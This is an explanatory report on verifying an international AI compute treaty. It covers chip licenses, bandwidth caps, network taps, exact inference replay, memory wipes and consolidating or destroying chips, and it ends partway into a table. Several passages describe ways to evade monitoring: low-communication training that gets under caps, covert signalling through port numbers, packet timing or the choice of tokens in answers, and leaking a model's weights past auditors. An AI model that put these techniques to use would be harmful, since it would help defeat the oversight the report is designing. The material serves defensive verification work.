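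A rough calculation shows why this looked promising. Suppose a developer has 100 pods of 128 H100s and puts a copy of a 400-billion-weight model in each. At two bytes per value, a full set of gradients is 0.8 terabytes. Developers commonly pool gradients by ring all-reduce, in which each of n participants transfers about 2(n − 1)/n times the size of the gradients, according to *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (2026). Each pod therefore has to send almost 1.6 terabytes per training step, or about 1,270 gigabits a second if a step takes ten seconds.

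Inference also needs fast links within a pod, because the chips holding a large model exchange data many times for every token. But little data has to leave the pod. If each chip produces 1,000 tokens a second at 200 bytes each, the whole pod sends out 0.2 gigabits a second. A cap of 1 gigabit a second would leave plenty of room for that, but it would stretch each training step to three and a half hours, so a run of 100,000 steps would take 40 years instead of 12 days.

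This calculation assumes that the pods pool their gradients at every step, but newer methods do not. With DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the groups combine their changes. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a later version that spreads out the traffic by combining a different part of the model each time.

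Developers can compress the changes too. The team behind Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, compressed them 146-fold with negligible loss of quality. Based on this result, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) assumes 150-fold compression in its simulations of larger runs. In most of these simulations, the groups combine their changes about every 19 steps. In the example above, these two measures would reduce the traffic by a factor of 2,850, to about 0.44 gigabits a second, less than half the cap. Lowering the cap to 0.2 gigabits a second, the minimum for inference, would only force the developer to combine changes less often, about every 42 steps.

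Experiments support the idea that large models can be trained over slow connections. In *DiLoCoX*, Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a 107-billion-parameter model over a connection of 1 gigabit a second. Their method was 357 times faster than ordinary gradient pooling, with negligible loss in how well the model learned. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that such methods become more effective as models grow.

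Slow connections still make training more expensive. Rahman simulated training on pods of 16 H100-equivalents linked by ordinary internet connections of 0.1 gigabits a second. Hardware for a run of 10^24 FLOP cost $1.6 million. At 10^25 FLOP it cost $31 million, and training this way was about three times as expensive as training at one site. At 10^26 FLOP it cost $3.8 billion, and the result was only as good as a model trained at one site with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, mainly because small pods don't have enough memory for a model of the ideal size. These figures are extrapolations, but they suggest that bandwidth caps work best when pods are small. However, small pods are also bad at running the largest models.

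A cheater could also tamper with a few devices and use them to carry gradients between pods, which would take less work than tampering with every chip. O'Gara and colleagues expect decentralized training to weaken workload reports and caps on cluster size the most. Licenses should hold up better, since they limit each chip's work wherever the chip is.

### Who controls the rules

Whoever signs the licenses can shut down the chips by refusing to renew their licenses. If the US government held the only key, it could switch off the chips in China's data centers. Surveillance is another worry. O'Gara and colleagues recall the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s with a built-in way for government agencies to listen to calls. It never caught on, partly because of privacy concerns and technical weaknesses.

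Supporters of FlexHEGs would have several governments share control of the devices. A device would accept new rules only if a set number of parties, say three out of five, had signed them, and major changes could require more signatures than minor ones. Each license could specify the oldest version of the rules it would work with, so that owners would have to install newer ones. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) suggested requiring an update about every three months.

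Joint control works better for new rules than for renewing licenses. Suppose the United States and China are the only signatories. If new rules need both signatures, neither country can impose them on the other. But if renewals also need both, each country can switch off the other's chips by withholding its signature. If one signature is enough, each can license itself to do whatever it likes. Adding more countries helps only if they don't side with either rival. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers extending existing rules when the signatories disagree, which would make a veto less useful for switching off another country's chips.

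Another safeguard is a permanent set of minimum rights, which Petrie and colleagues compare to a bill of rights. A chip with an expired license would still work in small clusters, for example, or run certain approved models. But nobody could force owners to accept changes to these rights, so any loophole would also be permanent. Low-communication training may already have created one, because the right to run small clusters is safe only if those clusters can't train a large model together.

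Petrie and colleagues originally planned for chips to enforce rules that governments had agreed on, with built-in limits on what future updates could do. They now think such limits are probably infeasible, at least in early versions, because engineers would have to define concepts such as "backdoor" precisely and write near-perfect firmware to enforce the limits. They believe the best way to protect owners is to use FlexHEGs mainly for verification, without forced updates.

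States could still make binding commitments. Each of two rival governments would lock its own chips to a rule for a fixed period, and the chips would attest that the lock was in place. If each side promised to renew its commitment well before the old one expired, a missed renewal would give the other some warning. No foreign government could switch the chips off, but either side could leave when its commitment ran out. A state with its own chip factories could leave even sooner by making new chips without guarantee processors.

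## The case for monitoring data centers with instruments outside the chip

Logging, metering and licensing rely on features inside the chip, which older chips often lack and a government might be able to defeat. Some researchers would therefore leave the chips unchanged and attach instruments to the data centers around them. The verification plan by Baker and colleagues includes a layer of network taps, which copy the traffic on a cable. The hardware engineering firm Amodo Design says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is building a pilot with taps on a rack of H200 chips. Cankaya presents the fullest design in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper.

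Cankaya wants a system that states could install in weeks or months, using parts that companies already make, ideally for less than 1 percent of the cost of the monitored hardware. Each side would bring its own processor and compare the results, so neither would have to trust a processor made by the other. But the design needs strict physical security, with guards and cameras to control who enters the data center and inspectors to check the wiring.

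The instruments would collect evidence about every piece of work. Cankaya doubts that totals, such as the compute used for training, would be enough to check compliance with most rules that states might want. The hardest violation to catch is an approved model doing forbidden work, such as planning a covert influence campaign. To catch it, the verifier has to examine the model's inputs and outputs.

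### One request, from arrival to audit

Suppose a customer sends a question to a model running on a pod of a few hundred chips. The pod has only one connection to the outside, and a tap copies everything that passes through that connection. The question and its answer are mixed in with file transfers, administrators' commands and other customers' traffic. The tap computes a hash of each group of packets without separating them by type. It has fixed circuits and no software, which leaves little for a hacker to attack.

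The hashes leave the tap over an optical fiber, and a splitter sends identical copies to the operator and the verifier. Both store the hashes and record when they arrived. The tap adds no timestamps, because someone could hide a message in their last digits. The operator keeps the traffic and recomputes the hashes from it to confirm that the tap has sent the verifier nothing but the hashes. The operator also writes a manifest stating what each series of hashes covers, such as the answer to a particular request.

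Months later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, including one that covers the customer's answer. The operator delivers the matching traffic to an isolated room inside the data center, along with the information needed to repeat the work. Each side's computers check the traffic against the hash, reconstruct the question and answer, and run the model again. They then check whether the model was on the approved list and whether the answer broke any rules, and a verdict leaves the room only if both sides' computers agree.

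An operator fails the audit if it can't produce the traffic or if the traffic doesn't match the hash. A rerun that gives a different answer is harder to interpret, because the cause could be a lie or a hardware fault. Cankaya leaves the rules for investigating such cases to negotiators, but warns that a verifier will soon wreck the agreement if it treats every glitch as a violation.

Random sampling keeps the amount of checking manageable. If a share p of the records is false, the chance that n random checks find at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If 3,000 checks find no false records, the verifier can be 95 percent confident that no more than 0.1 percent of the records are false, however many records there are. At a site with 100,000 H100s, however, 0.1 percent of the work is equivalent to the output of 100 chips, which could pass 10^24 FLOP in about two months. With 30,000 checks,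 the undetected work could be limited to the output of ten chips, which would need about 19 months.

### Where the taps go

Engineers call traffic between a data center and the outside world "north-south" and traffic among its machines "east-west". North-south links carry far less data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 100,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, would send out about 40 gigabytes a second. An H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with neighboring chips, so the whole site's output would use less than a twentieth of the bandwidth between one chip and its neighbors.

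Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps on the outside links would add less than 0.01 percent to the upfront cost of a data center, while taps on the internal links would add 0.2 to 1.5 percent, even if they recorded only random samples. The estimate for outside links assumes that total outside traffic is at most about 100 times the volume of customers' requests and answers. Researchers still need to measure how much traffic real data centers send.

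Internal links are also more sensitive to delay and harder to tap. A tap on optical fiber can be as simple as two fused strands of glass that divert part of the light. But data centers use copper for many links shorter than 3 to 5 meters, including those within a rack, and passive splitters like this don't work on copper. Tapping copper would require either a device that reads the electrical signal and sends it on, or a monitoring port added by the switch manufacturer. Cankaya expects either option to take at least a year to reach production. Taps on the fibers between racks would be easier to install but would miss traffic that stays within a rack.

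Inference is easier to monitor than training because a pod of a few hundred chips can run a large model by itself, so a tap on its outside link records every question and answer. A large training run spans many pods, which have to exchange gradients. The verifier could put the whole training cluster inside one perimeter, but a tap at the edge would record only the data going in and any weights coming out, not the steps in between. Otherwise, the verifier would need to tap the fast links that carry gradients and checkpoints, which would produce huge tables of numbers that mean little until the operator explains which run they came from.

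Limiting the bandwidth of these links would be simpler than recording their traffic. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which bandwidth limits distinguished training from inference. Amodo has built a prototype that uses programmable network cards to apply the limits to each tray of chips. Both states could inspect these cards without redesigning a chip. However, training methods that need little communication between chips would weaken these limits, just as they weaken caps inside the chip.

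### A gateway that removes hidden messages

Ordinary-looking network traffic can contain hidden messages. A computer that opens a network connection, for example, can choose its own port number. An accomplice who chose between ports 5000 and 5001 could send one bit per connection, or about 10 megabytes a day at 1,000 connections a second.

The "Secure Gateway Device" that Cankaya and colleagues propose would rewrite traffic as well as record it. The device would sit just inside the data center, after the point where the outside encryption ends. It would replace port numbers and other freely chosen values in packet headers with random ones, and keep a table so that replies still reached the right connection. Because either side could hide messages in the random values if it chose them alone, each would commit to a number before seeing the other's, and the device would combine the two. It would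 also hold packets briefly and release them on a fixed schedule, so that an operator couldn't signal through their timing.

If each hash covered a single token, the verifier could identify the token by hashing all 200,000 or so tokens in a typical model's vocabulary and finding the match. Grouping at least ten tokens, or 100 packets, under each hash would make guessing impractical.

Storing the data seems affordable. In the least efficient format, a site with 100,000 chips would send out about 1,260 petabytes a year. Hard drives to hold that much would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the data center's cost.

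Nobody has built the gateway yet, although engineers have built devices that clean packet headers at 100 gigabits a second for a single trusted owner. Even a perfect gateway wouldn't limit what an accomplice could hide in the wording of prompts. An operator could also signal by faking hardware failures and choosing where each answer breaks off, but at normal failure rates a site with 200,000 chips could send only about a kilobit a day this way.

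The biggest gap is in the model's answers. If auditors accept small differences when they rerun a request, the operator can choose among the acceptable answers to encode a message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this would leak about 0.1 bits per token. At full capacity, 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. The strength of the scheme's guarantees therefore depends on how precisely auditors can repeat the work.

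### Why a second run gives different numbers

Chips round each sum during inference, as they do in training, so the order of the additions affects the result. When sums are rounded to three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, but adding the two 0.4s together first gives 101. The order depends on the type of chip, the software and the batch size, which is the number of requests the chip processes together. A busy server uses larger batches, so the same question may produce slightly different numbers at different times of day.

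A tiny numerical difference usually doesn't change which token the model picks. But if two tokens are almost equally likely, it can, and the rest of the answer may then change too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test that ran one prompt 1,000 times through a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters and got 80 different answers, even though the software always chose the most likely token.

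### Exact replay

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports that these differences are rarely random. Cankaya ran Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM models on rented NVIDIA chips with two common, unmodified inference programs. Under the same conditions, repeated runs generally matched to the last bit, even on different chips of the same type. The exceptions were some models with weights compressed to integers, whose software let parallel parts of the chip add their results in whatever order they finished. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that convert text into lists of numbers. Repeated runs matched, but the batch size could affect the result.

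To make exact replay possible, an operator has to record five things:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights, in the number format used
- how the operator divided the model among chips
- the software versions, including any custom code
- the batch size each time the model ran

Only the batch size changes constantly during normal operation, and recording it takes one whole number per pass through the model.

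The verifier can then repeat the work on the same type of chip or imitate that chip in software. Cankaya wrote an emulator that runs on ordinary processors and reproduces each rounding step. In tests on parts of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, its results exactly matched those of four types of NVIDIA chip running an open-source math library. With NVIDIA's own library, the emulator and the H100 disagreed on 37.9 percent of values in one operation when the input was 100 tokens long, because the library had switched to undocumented code. The mismatch disappeared at 250 tokens.

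Emulation is slow, but checking only a sample of requests limits the computing power needed. Cankaya considers a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token and an audit of 3,200 requests a day, each 6,000 tokens long. The basic arithmetic would occupy about three server processors, and emulating the rounding would raise this to at least 30.

Exact replay could also expose hidden work. Adding undeclared requests to a batch often changes the rounding of the declared ones, so their results no longer match a replay at the recorded batch size. In tests, however, batch size made no difference to the result when models read prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. Replaying on a different type of chip didn't reveal hidden requests either, because differences between the chips masked the effect of batch size. Some newer software, including DeepSeek's for its V4 models, is designed to give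 the same result for any batch size. That makes replay easier but removes this evidence of hidden work, so a treaty might have to require software that preserves it.

Cankaya tested only inference and only NVIDIA chips, and the emulator doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which include most frontier models. Training is harder to replay because its software more often adds results in the order they arrive. Software that adds them in a fixed order exists, and Cankaya notes that frontier developers already prefer it, partly because it makes training more stable.

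### Statistical checks

A verifier that can't reproduce the operator's exact setup can instead test whether the differences are larger than noise in an honest run would explain. Karvonen and colleagues developed Token-DiFR to do this. Models usually choose tokens partly at random, by adding random numbers to the score of each possible token and picking the highest total. The operator reveals the seed that produced the random numbers, and the verifier uses it to work out which token its own machine would have chosen. If the two choices match, the token scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the gap between the two choices' totals on the verifier's machine. The verifier averages the scores over many tokens and flags the batch if the average exceeds a threshold.

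The researchers tested two models with 8 billion parameters and one with 30 billion, and collected about a million tokens from each model in each of nine setups. Some setups were honest but used different chips or software. Others contained a deliberate error, such as compressing the weights to 4 bits or using the wrong random seed. In the honest setups, more than 98 percent of tokens matched.

The researchers scored detection on a scale where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing, and set the false-alarm rate at 1 percent. Token-DiFR scored above 0.999 for 4-bit compression after 300 tokens. Subtler changes, such as storing the model's working memory at lower precision, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. With the 30-billion-parameter model, the basic method could reliably detect a small increase in randomness when the verifier's setup matched the operator's, but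 not when the honest setups used different types of chip.

A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed records of the model's internal calculations. It detected 4-bit compression from just two tokens. But a cheat could write any text, run the approved model over it and submit the resulting record, so the method shows that the approved model processed the text but not that it wrote it.

These results are good enough for a customer checking whether a cloud provider is cutting corners, but a treaty verifier faces harder problems. False alarms are a risk, as in replays of training, although checking more tokens could resolve some of them. A state could also keep its deviations within the permitted noise, which is how the estimated leak of 0.1 bits per token arises. Exact replay would prevent this, so it should be the goal wherever operators can keep the necessary records. Statistical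 checks would still be useful on chips and software that the verifier can't reproduce.

### Keeping the perimeter closed

The tapped cable has to be the only way for data to get in or out. An operator might try to make its servers signal through radio waves, sound, heat or small changes in the electricity they draw. Cankaya expects radio and power lines to be the fastest routes and would defend them first. Shielded enclosures and power-line filters would weaken the signals, jammers would drown them out, and the verifier's sensors would raise an alarm if they detected suspicious transmissions.

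Governments already build rooms that block nearly all such signals from escaping, but the equipment isn't suited to mass production. Manufacturers make the best power-line filters in small numbers and assemble and test them mostly by hand. Cankaya thinks a cheaper defense could keep leaks below a few kilobits per second, and that this is far more achievable than stopping them entirely. Nobody has yet shown that such a defense would work at a large data center.

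A leak of one kilobit a second would take about 250 years to carry a one-terabyte model out of a data center. But it could carry nearly 60 tokens of text a second, faster than most people read, because a token from a typical vocabulary takes about 17 bits. A state could therefore keep a forbidden model inside the data center and still receive its answers.

### Work that never leaves

An outside tap can make it difficult to get results out, but it can't prevent the work itself, as Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge. An operator could train a forbidden model, leave it on the servers, and collect it when the state withdrew from the treaty. The verifier therefore also needs evidence of what the machines are doing between messages. Internal taps and power measurements could provide some of it. Auditors could also add up the declared work and check whether it accounts for the chips' full capacity.

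A verifier can use a memory challenge to check for a hidden model, which has to be stored somewhere. The verifier has the operator fill every machine's memory with random-looking data, leaving no room for anything else, then asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations and times the replies. A machine that has kept a hidden model must have discarded some of the data, so it has to recompute the missing part or fetch it from elsewhere, and either should take longer.

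According to Cankaya, reading from a server's own memory typically takes about 70 to 200 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another server over a fast network takes one to two microseconds. Timing noise on a carefully tuned connection ranges from tens to the low hundreds of nanoseconds, so the difference should be measurable. But Cankaya knows of no experiment that has used a network probe to distinguish one server's memory from another's.

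Amodo's *Memory Wipes* describes a first test of the filling step. Sending enough random data to fill a rack would take two to three hours over a 400-gigabit link, so Amodo sends only a short seed, which the machine uses to compute a long series of values, each depending on earlier ones. A cheat who discarded a value would have to repeat at least 65,536 calculations to recover it. The server processor Amodo tested could do only about 40,900 in a millisecond, so a one-millisecond deadline would expose the cheat.

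Amodo tested a basic version of the wipe on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, and overwrote more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of memory and all of an attached drive. From speeds measured on a server with H200 chips, the company estimates that wiping one tray of NVIDIA's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes, not counting its disks, which are much slower. A one-terabyte drive advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second averaged about 160 and took more than an hour and a half to fill, so a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of storage could take over a day.

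The test assumed a deadline long enough for a machine to fetch data from a neighbor hundreds of times. The verifier would therefore have to wipe all the connected machines at once or physically disconnect them. Amodo hasn't yet demonstrated a simultaneous wipe, worked out how long the questioning would take, or found a way to wipe the network switches, which also have memory. It expects to leave less than a gigabyte unwiped, far too little to hold a frontier model.

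If wipes worked at full scale, they could sharply limit hidden training. Suppose an operator secretly used 100 of the 10,000 H100s at a site that the verifier wiped every week. Even at peak speed, those chips could perform only 1.2 × 10^23 operations before a wipe erased their progress, about an eighth of the lowest proposed limit. A weekly wipe of 43 minutes would take up 0.4 percent of the site's working time. If wiping the disks took a full day, the site would lose 14 percent, so Amodo is looking at ways to wipe disks in parallel or move storage out of the trays.

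## The case for gathering, sealing and destroying chips

An inspector can confirm with a meter that a chip has no power, which is easier than working out what a running chip is computing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out a draft treaty that relies on this difference. States would move their AI chips into a limited number of declared sites, let inspectors monitor them, and switch off any chips whose use nobody could verify.

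*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* describes direct physical control of data centers as the most straightforward way to govern compute, but notes that commercial and strategic pressures often put chips where oversight is weak. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only one requires states to gather their chips. Scher and colleagues at MIRI think today's chips have such limited security that the only feasible alternative to gathering them is to destroy the existing stock.

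### How large a holding must move

The draft covers any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips count as a group if they are in the same place, work together on a job, or exchange more than 25 gigabits a second. A group is also covered if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. The memory limit is meant to make it harder to spread a large training run over many small holdings. A single NVL72 rack exceeds the limits, and so do three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building.

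Sixteen H100s running at half their peak 8-bit speed would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, where the draft's monitoring begins, and about two years to reach 10^24, where its ban begins. Rahman's simulations suggest that someone who trained across several such holdings could get there much sooner. The draft forbids this, but no inspector would be at any of the sites. Scher and colleagues accept that the limit might have to fall to eight H100s, although they expect even a limit of 16 to be difficult to enforce.

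Most chips could stay where they are. Data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could keep their chips, under private ownership, once they had inspectors, cameras and tamper-evident fittings. Owners of clusters below 1,000 would send their chips to a secured site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments could buy these chips outright or offer their owners cheap electricity. Inspectors should be able to reach every site within 12 hours of landing at an international airport.

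### From declaration to locked racks

Owners would declare their chips to their government, which would compare the declarations with manufacturers' sales records. Each state would then have 120 days to give the treaty's technical body a register of the location, type, number and network connections of its chips, with serial numbers where they exist. The state would update the register every 90 days.

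The plan is to start monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The smallest covered clusters could take two years, which is hard to reconcile with the draft's own requirement that states consolidate everything within 120 days.

A state that wanted to hide chips would try to move them before the count, so inspectors would go to the major data centers immediately while aircraft watched for suspicious activity. Later transfers would need approval and 14 days' notice, and inspectors could observe them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers a similar rule that would allow powerful chips only in factories, data centers, storage sites, elimination sites or time-limited transit between them. An inspector who found a large stock anywhere else would have evidence of a violation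 without having to find out how the chips had been used.

On arrival, inspectors would count the chips and match their serial numbers to the register. MIRI says states could begin such inspections almost immediately with current technology, if they granted access. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates both periodic inspections and continuous monitoring of data centers as technologically ready. It rates centralizing the chips lower because that would take significant effort.

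A count of chips can go out of date if people are able to move chips in or out of the site. Seals on racks would show whether anyone had opened them, and cameras would record who did. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes the International Atomic Energy Agency's tamper-evident seals as the most significant precedent for detailed hardware inspection. The agency has more than 23,000 seals and over 1,400 cameras at nuclear facilities. But Cankaya would not rely on seals or the physical fingerprints of chips alone to protect against tampering and counterfeits, which is one reason to keep guards at the site as well.

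Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles as a precedent for monitoring entrances. For 13 years it let inspectors monitor the gates of designated former missile plants, but not go inside. They could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to carry a relevant missile. Unlike a missile, an H100 fits in a backpack, so monitoring a data center's entrances would require searching people as well as vehicles.

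Permanent cameras would also depart from most arms control between rivals. AMC Insights (2026), a publication of the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, found that international institutions use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as treaty parties that inspect each other directly. The draft combines the two models. A technical body would coordinate the monitoring, and the United States and China would also verify each other's compliance independently.

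### Keeping idle chips idle

If the technical body decided it could not rule out forbidden work at a site, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would continuously verify that they stayed off. Gathering the chips makes this easier because, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, an operator can cut the power to an entire facility from one point. They expect complete shutdown to remain reliable even when other forms of monitoring leave doubts.

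Secret use of a few chips is easier to detect from power readings when the rest are switched off. Sixteen H100s at full power draw about 11 kilowatts. In a working data center with 10,000 of them, that is roughly a tenth of a percent of the total, which normal variation could easily hide. In a building where the chips are shut down and only lights, cameras and ventilation need electricity, an extra 11 kilowatts should be obvious. A cheater might bring in batteries or a generator, so inspectors would also want to disconnect the racks, seal the cables and watch for heat. The draft leaves such details to the technical body. None of these checks requires anyone to trust the chips' firmware or see the owner's code.

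But a shutdown is easy to reverse. A state that expelled the inspectors and reconnected 100,000 H100s could pass 10^24 FLOP in under three hours at half of peak speed. Rivals would know at once that it had broken the agreement, but they would have almost no time to respond. Removing the chips from their servers and storing them elsewhere would add some delay, and destroying them would add much more.

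### Witnessed destruction

Scher and colleagues estimate that if states decommissioned both the existing chips and the supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the capacity to develop superintelligence. They still prefer to keep the chips, because they think monitoring can work and want people to go on using today's AI. Their draft requires destruction mainly of broken or retired chips. A state that withdrew would also have to surrender its covered clusters or permanently disable them during a 12-month notice period. A government leaving to build more powerful AI would have little reason to comply, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear program after the country left the nuclear nonproliferation treaty.

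The draft requires approved methods, supervision and a certificate for every act of destruction, but leaves the technical details to an annex that nobody has written. In a workable procedure, inspectors from both sides might match each chip to the register, test it, watch a machine grind it up, and then strike off its serial number. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides a precedent. States declared 97 production facilities under it, and inspectors verified the destruction of most of them.

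A state could cheat by handing over broken chips and keeping the working ones. The draft discourages this by counting broken chips as working until the technical body certifies their destruction. Handing in a broken chip therefore removes only that chip from the register, and the state still has to account for the others. Governments could also buy broken chips cheaply to stop anyone from repairing them for use elsewhere.

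A state might instead hand over a dead or counterfeit chip marked with a working chip's serial number. The test before destruction should expose this if it requires the chip to run a set calculation at its rated speed. A counterfeit that passed would have to be about as powerful as the real chip, so destroying it would reduce the state's computing power by about as much. Stored chips would have to be retested, because someone could swap them later.

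No test can help with chips that a state never declared. Suppose two governments agree to destroy 90 percent of their chips. If one hides 5 percent of its stock and destroys 90 percent of the rest, it keeps 14.5 percent of its original stock instead of the agreed 10 percent.

Salvaged parts are another possible loophole. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, which only three companies make, so a state that could produce its own processors might want to recover the memory from discarded chips. The draft prohibits salvaging or reselling any component without permission, so inspectors would have to see the memory destroyed along with the processor. Permission would be easier to justify for a part such as a heat sink, which is not a bottleneck in making AI chips.

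### The chips that already exist

The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (January 2026) reported that the world's stock of these chips had reached the equivalent of 15 million H100s and needed more than 10 gigawatts of power. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a later total of 20.2 million chips, apparently also in H100 equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of the computing power at the end of that year was less than a year old.

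Nearly all of the stock of AI chips comes from five suppliers: NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei. NVIDIA's chips span several generations, from the A100 through the H100, which arrived in late 2022, to the Blackwell chips of 2025. The clusters that Air Street Press tracks contain 460,904 chips of the H100's generation and 41,208 A100s.

Scher and colleagues argue that a treaty should cover old chips as well as new ones, even though the stock is growing quickly, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not on their share of the total. One percent of 15 million H100-equivalents is 150,000. Running at 40 percent of peak speed, that many chips would exceed even the highest proposed limit, 10^27 FLOP, in about 97 days.

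Recent chips have secure enclaves, which a firmware update could use to report a chip's location or how its owner was using it. Manufacturers could bundle the update with security patches to encourage owners to install it. But owners could refuse, and Scher and colleagues don't expect the security of current chips to withstand an attack by a state. Firmware would therefore be most useful against companies and smugglers. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about adding a separate security processor to existing chips. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years.

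Other chips would need external instruments, such as Cankaya's network taps, which could in principle work with any supplier's chips. But the tests of exact replay covered only NVIDIA chips. Until someone repeats those tests on chips from Google, Amazon and Huawei, a verifier would have weaker evidence about those chips and more reason to demand that they stay switched off.

Older accelerators are less powerful but can still exceed the draft's limits. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100, but its larger version has the same 80 gigabytes of memory. Seventeen of these would exceed the memory limit with the computing power of only five or six H100s. Older chips also do less work per unit of electricity, so a state that had to give up some of its chips would lose least by giving up the older ones first.

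Most consumer graphics cards would stay with their owners. Roughly 50 of NVIDIA's RTX 4090 gaming cards in one place would exceed the draft's limits. MIRI considers most graphics cards outside data centers too weak to need monitoring for now. Barnett and colleagues rate controls on consumer hardware in their lowest category of readiness. Scher and colleagues doubt that monitoring home computers is possible and consider it morally undesirable.

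Better algorithms could make this exemption unsafe. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a limit of 16 H100s would have to drop below a single H100 in about two and a half years to give the same protection. Their draft therefore also restricts research that would make training more efficient. Inspectors couldn't verify that restriction by counting chips, so verification would depend on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

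### Cost, concentration and military refusal

Switching off chips would waste a great deal of money. At $500,000 for 16 H100s, the equivalent of 15 million H100s would cost about $470 billion, although newer chips provide more computing power per dollar. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) calls shutdown a last resort because it would eliminate the economic benefits of running AI models.

The draft treaty would let existing models keep running at monitored sites and switch off only the chips that inspectors can't verify. How much this reduces the losses depends on the verification technology. Scher and colleagues expect that, until better technology matures, chips would have to be either monitored continuously on site or turned off. The losses would therefore be greatest in the treaty's first years, when governments would have the least experience of its benefits.

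Gathering chips also makes them easier to bomb, sabotage or seize. Scher and colleagues see this partly as an advantage, because a state is less likely to break the agreement if its rivals could quickly disable its data centers. They don't require sites to be far from cities, since they think a violator's data centers could probably be shut down without much collateral damage. A government that feared a surprise attack might see this vulnerability as a drawback. But its largest data centers are already hard to hide, so consolidation would mainly expose the smaller ones.

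The plan would also concentrate political power. Governments would gain more control over computing and researchers, and the United States and China would initially be the only members of the council in charge. Scher and colleagues answer that an unrestricted race could leave superintelligence in the hands of one to ten people, which they consider a much greater threat to freedom. They suggest limiting the new powers with multilateral controls, narrow mandates and transparency. Their argument will persuade only people who expect superintelligence fairly soon. Unless the council admitted more members, other countries would also have to accept rules that the two powers could change without their consent.

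Military data centers may be the hardest to include. Barnett warns that states may refuse to let anyone track the chips in them. Exempting these sites would be dangerous, because a site with 10,000 H100s could pass 10^24 FLOP in about a day and a half at 40 percent of peak speed. The draft would let sensitive sites rely more on automated checks and admit fewer foreign inspectors, but its designers concede that other states might consider this unfair.

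Barnett finds some encouragement in the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Leaders probably wouldn't accept similar inspections of AI sites today, but might if they believed the alternative was a race to catastrophe. The precedent fits best when the chips are off, because foreign inspectors could count sealed racks much as Americans counted Soviet missiles. Chips in daily use for intelligence or war planning would also require some check on what they were computing.

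## The case that controlling hardware cannot secure a treaty

Chip logs, usage meters, network taps and guarded sites all depend on the assumption that a state needs a large, visible stock of AI chips to build a dangerous model. Skeptics can accept that this is true today, but they argue that it becomes less true every year. Even if a treaty worked as planned and inspectors accounted for every chip in every declared data center, a rival could build the forbidden model on a few racks elsewhere.

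### How a fixed threshold loses its meaning

The compute needed to reach a given capability falls each year. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although better data contributes to it too. The usual estimate is that the compute needed falls by a factor of three per year, based on a study of models released between 2012 and 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of roughly two to six.

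Newer estimates differ far more. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay fixed. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each capability level with the least compute. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year in the median trend and 60-fold in a weighted average. MIRI expects a fall of about 20-fold for the following year.

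Suppose a treaty bans training above 10^24 FLOP and never changes that limit. When the treaty begins, a particular model takes 10^26 FLOP to train, somewhat more than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. If the compute needed to train that model falls by a factor of r each year, it reaches the limit after log 100 / log r years. At a factor of three, this takes 4.2 years, after which anyone can train the model without breaking the rule.

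The table also shows when 16 H100s, the most that MIRI's draft treaty leaves unmonitored, could train the same model in a year at 40 percent of peak speed. The slowest rate is Rahman's assumption for a world where a treaty restricts AI research.

| Yearly fall in compute required | Basis | Years until the model takes 10^24 FLOP | Years until 16 H100s can train it in a year |
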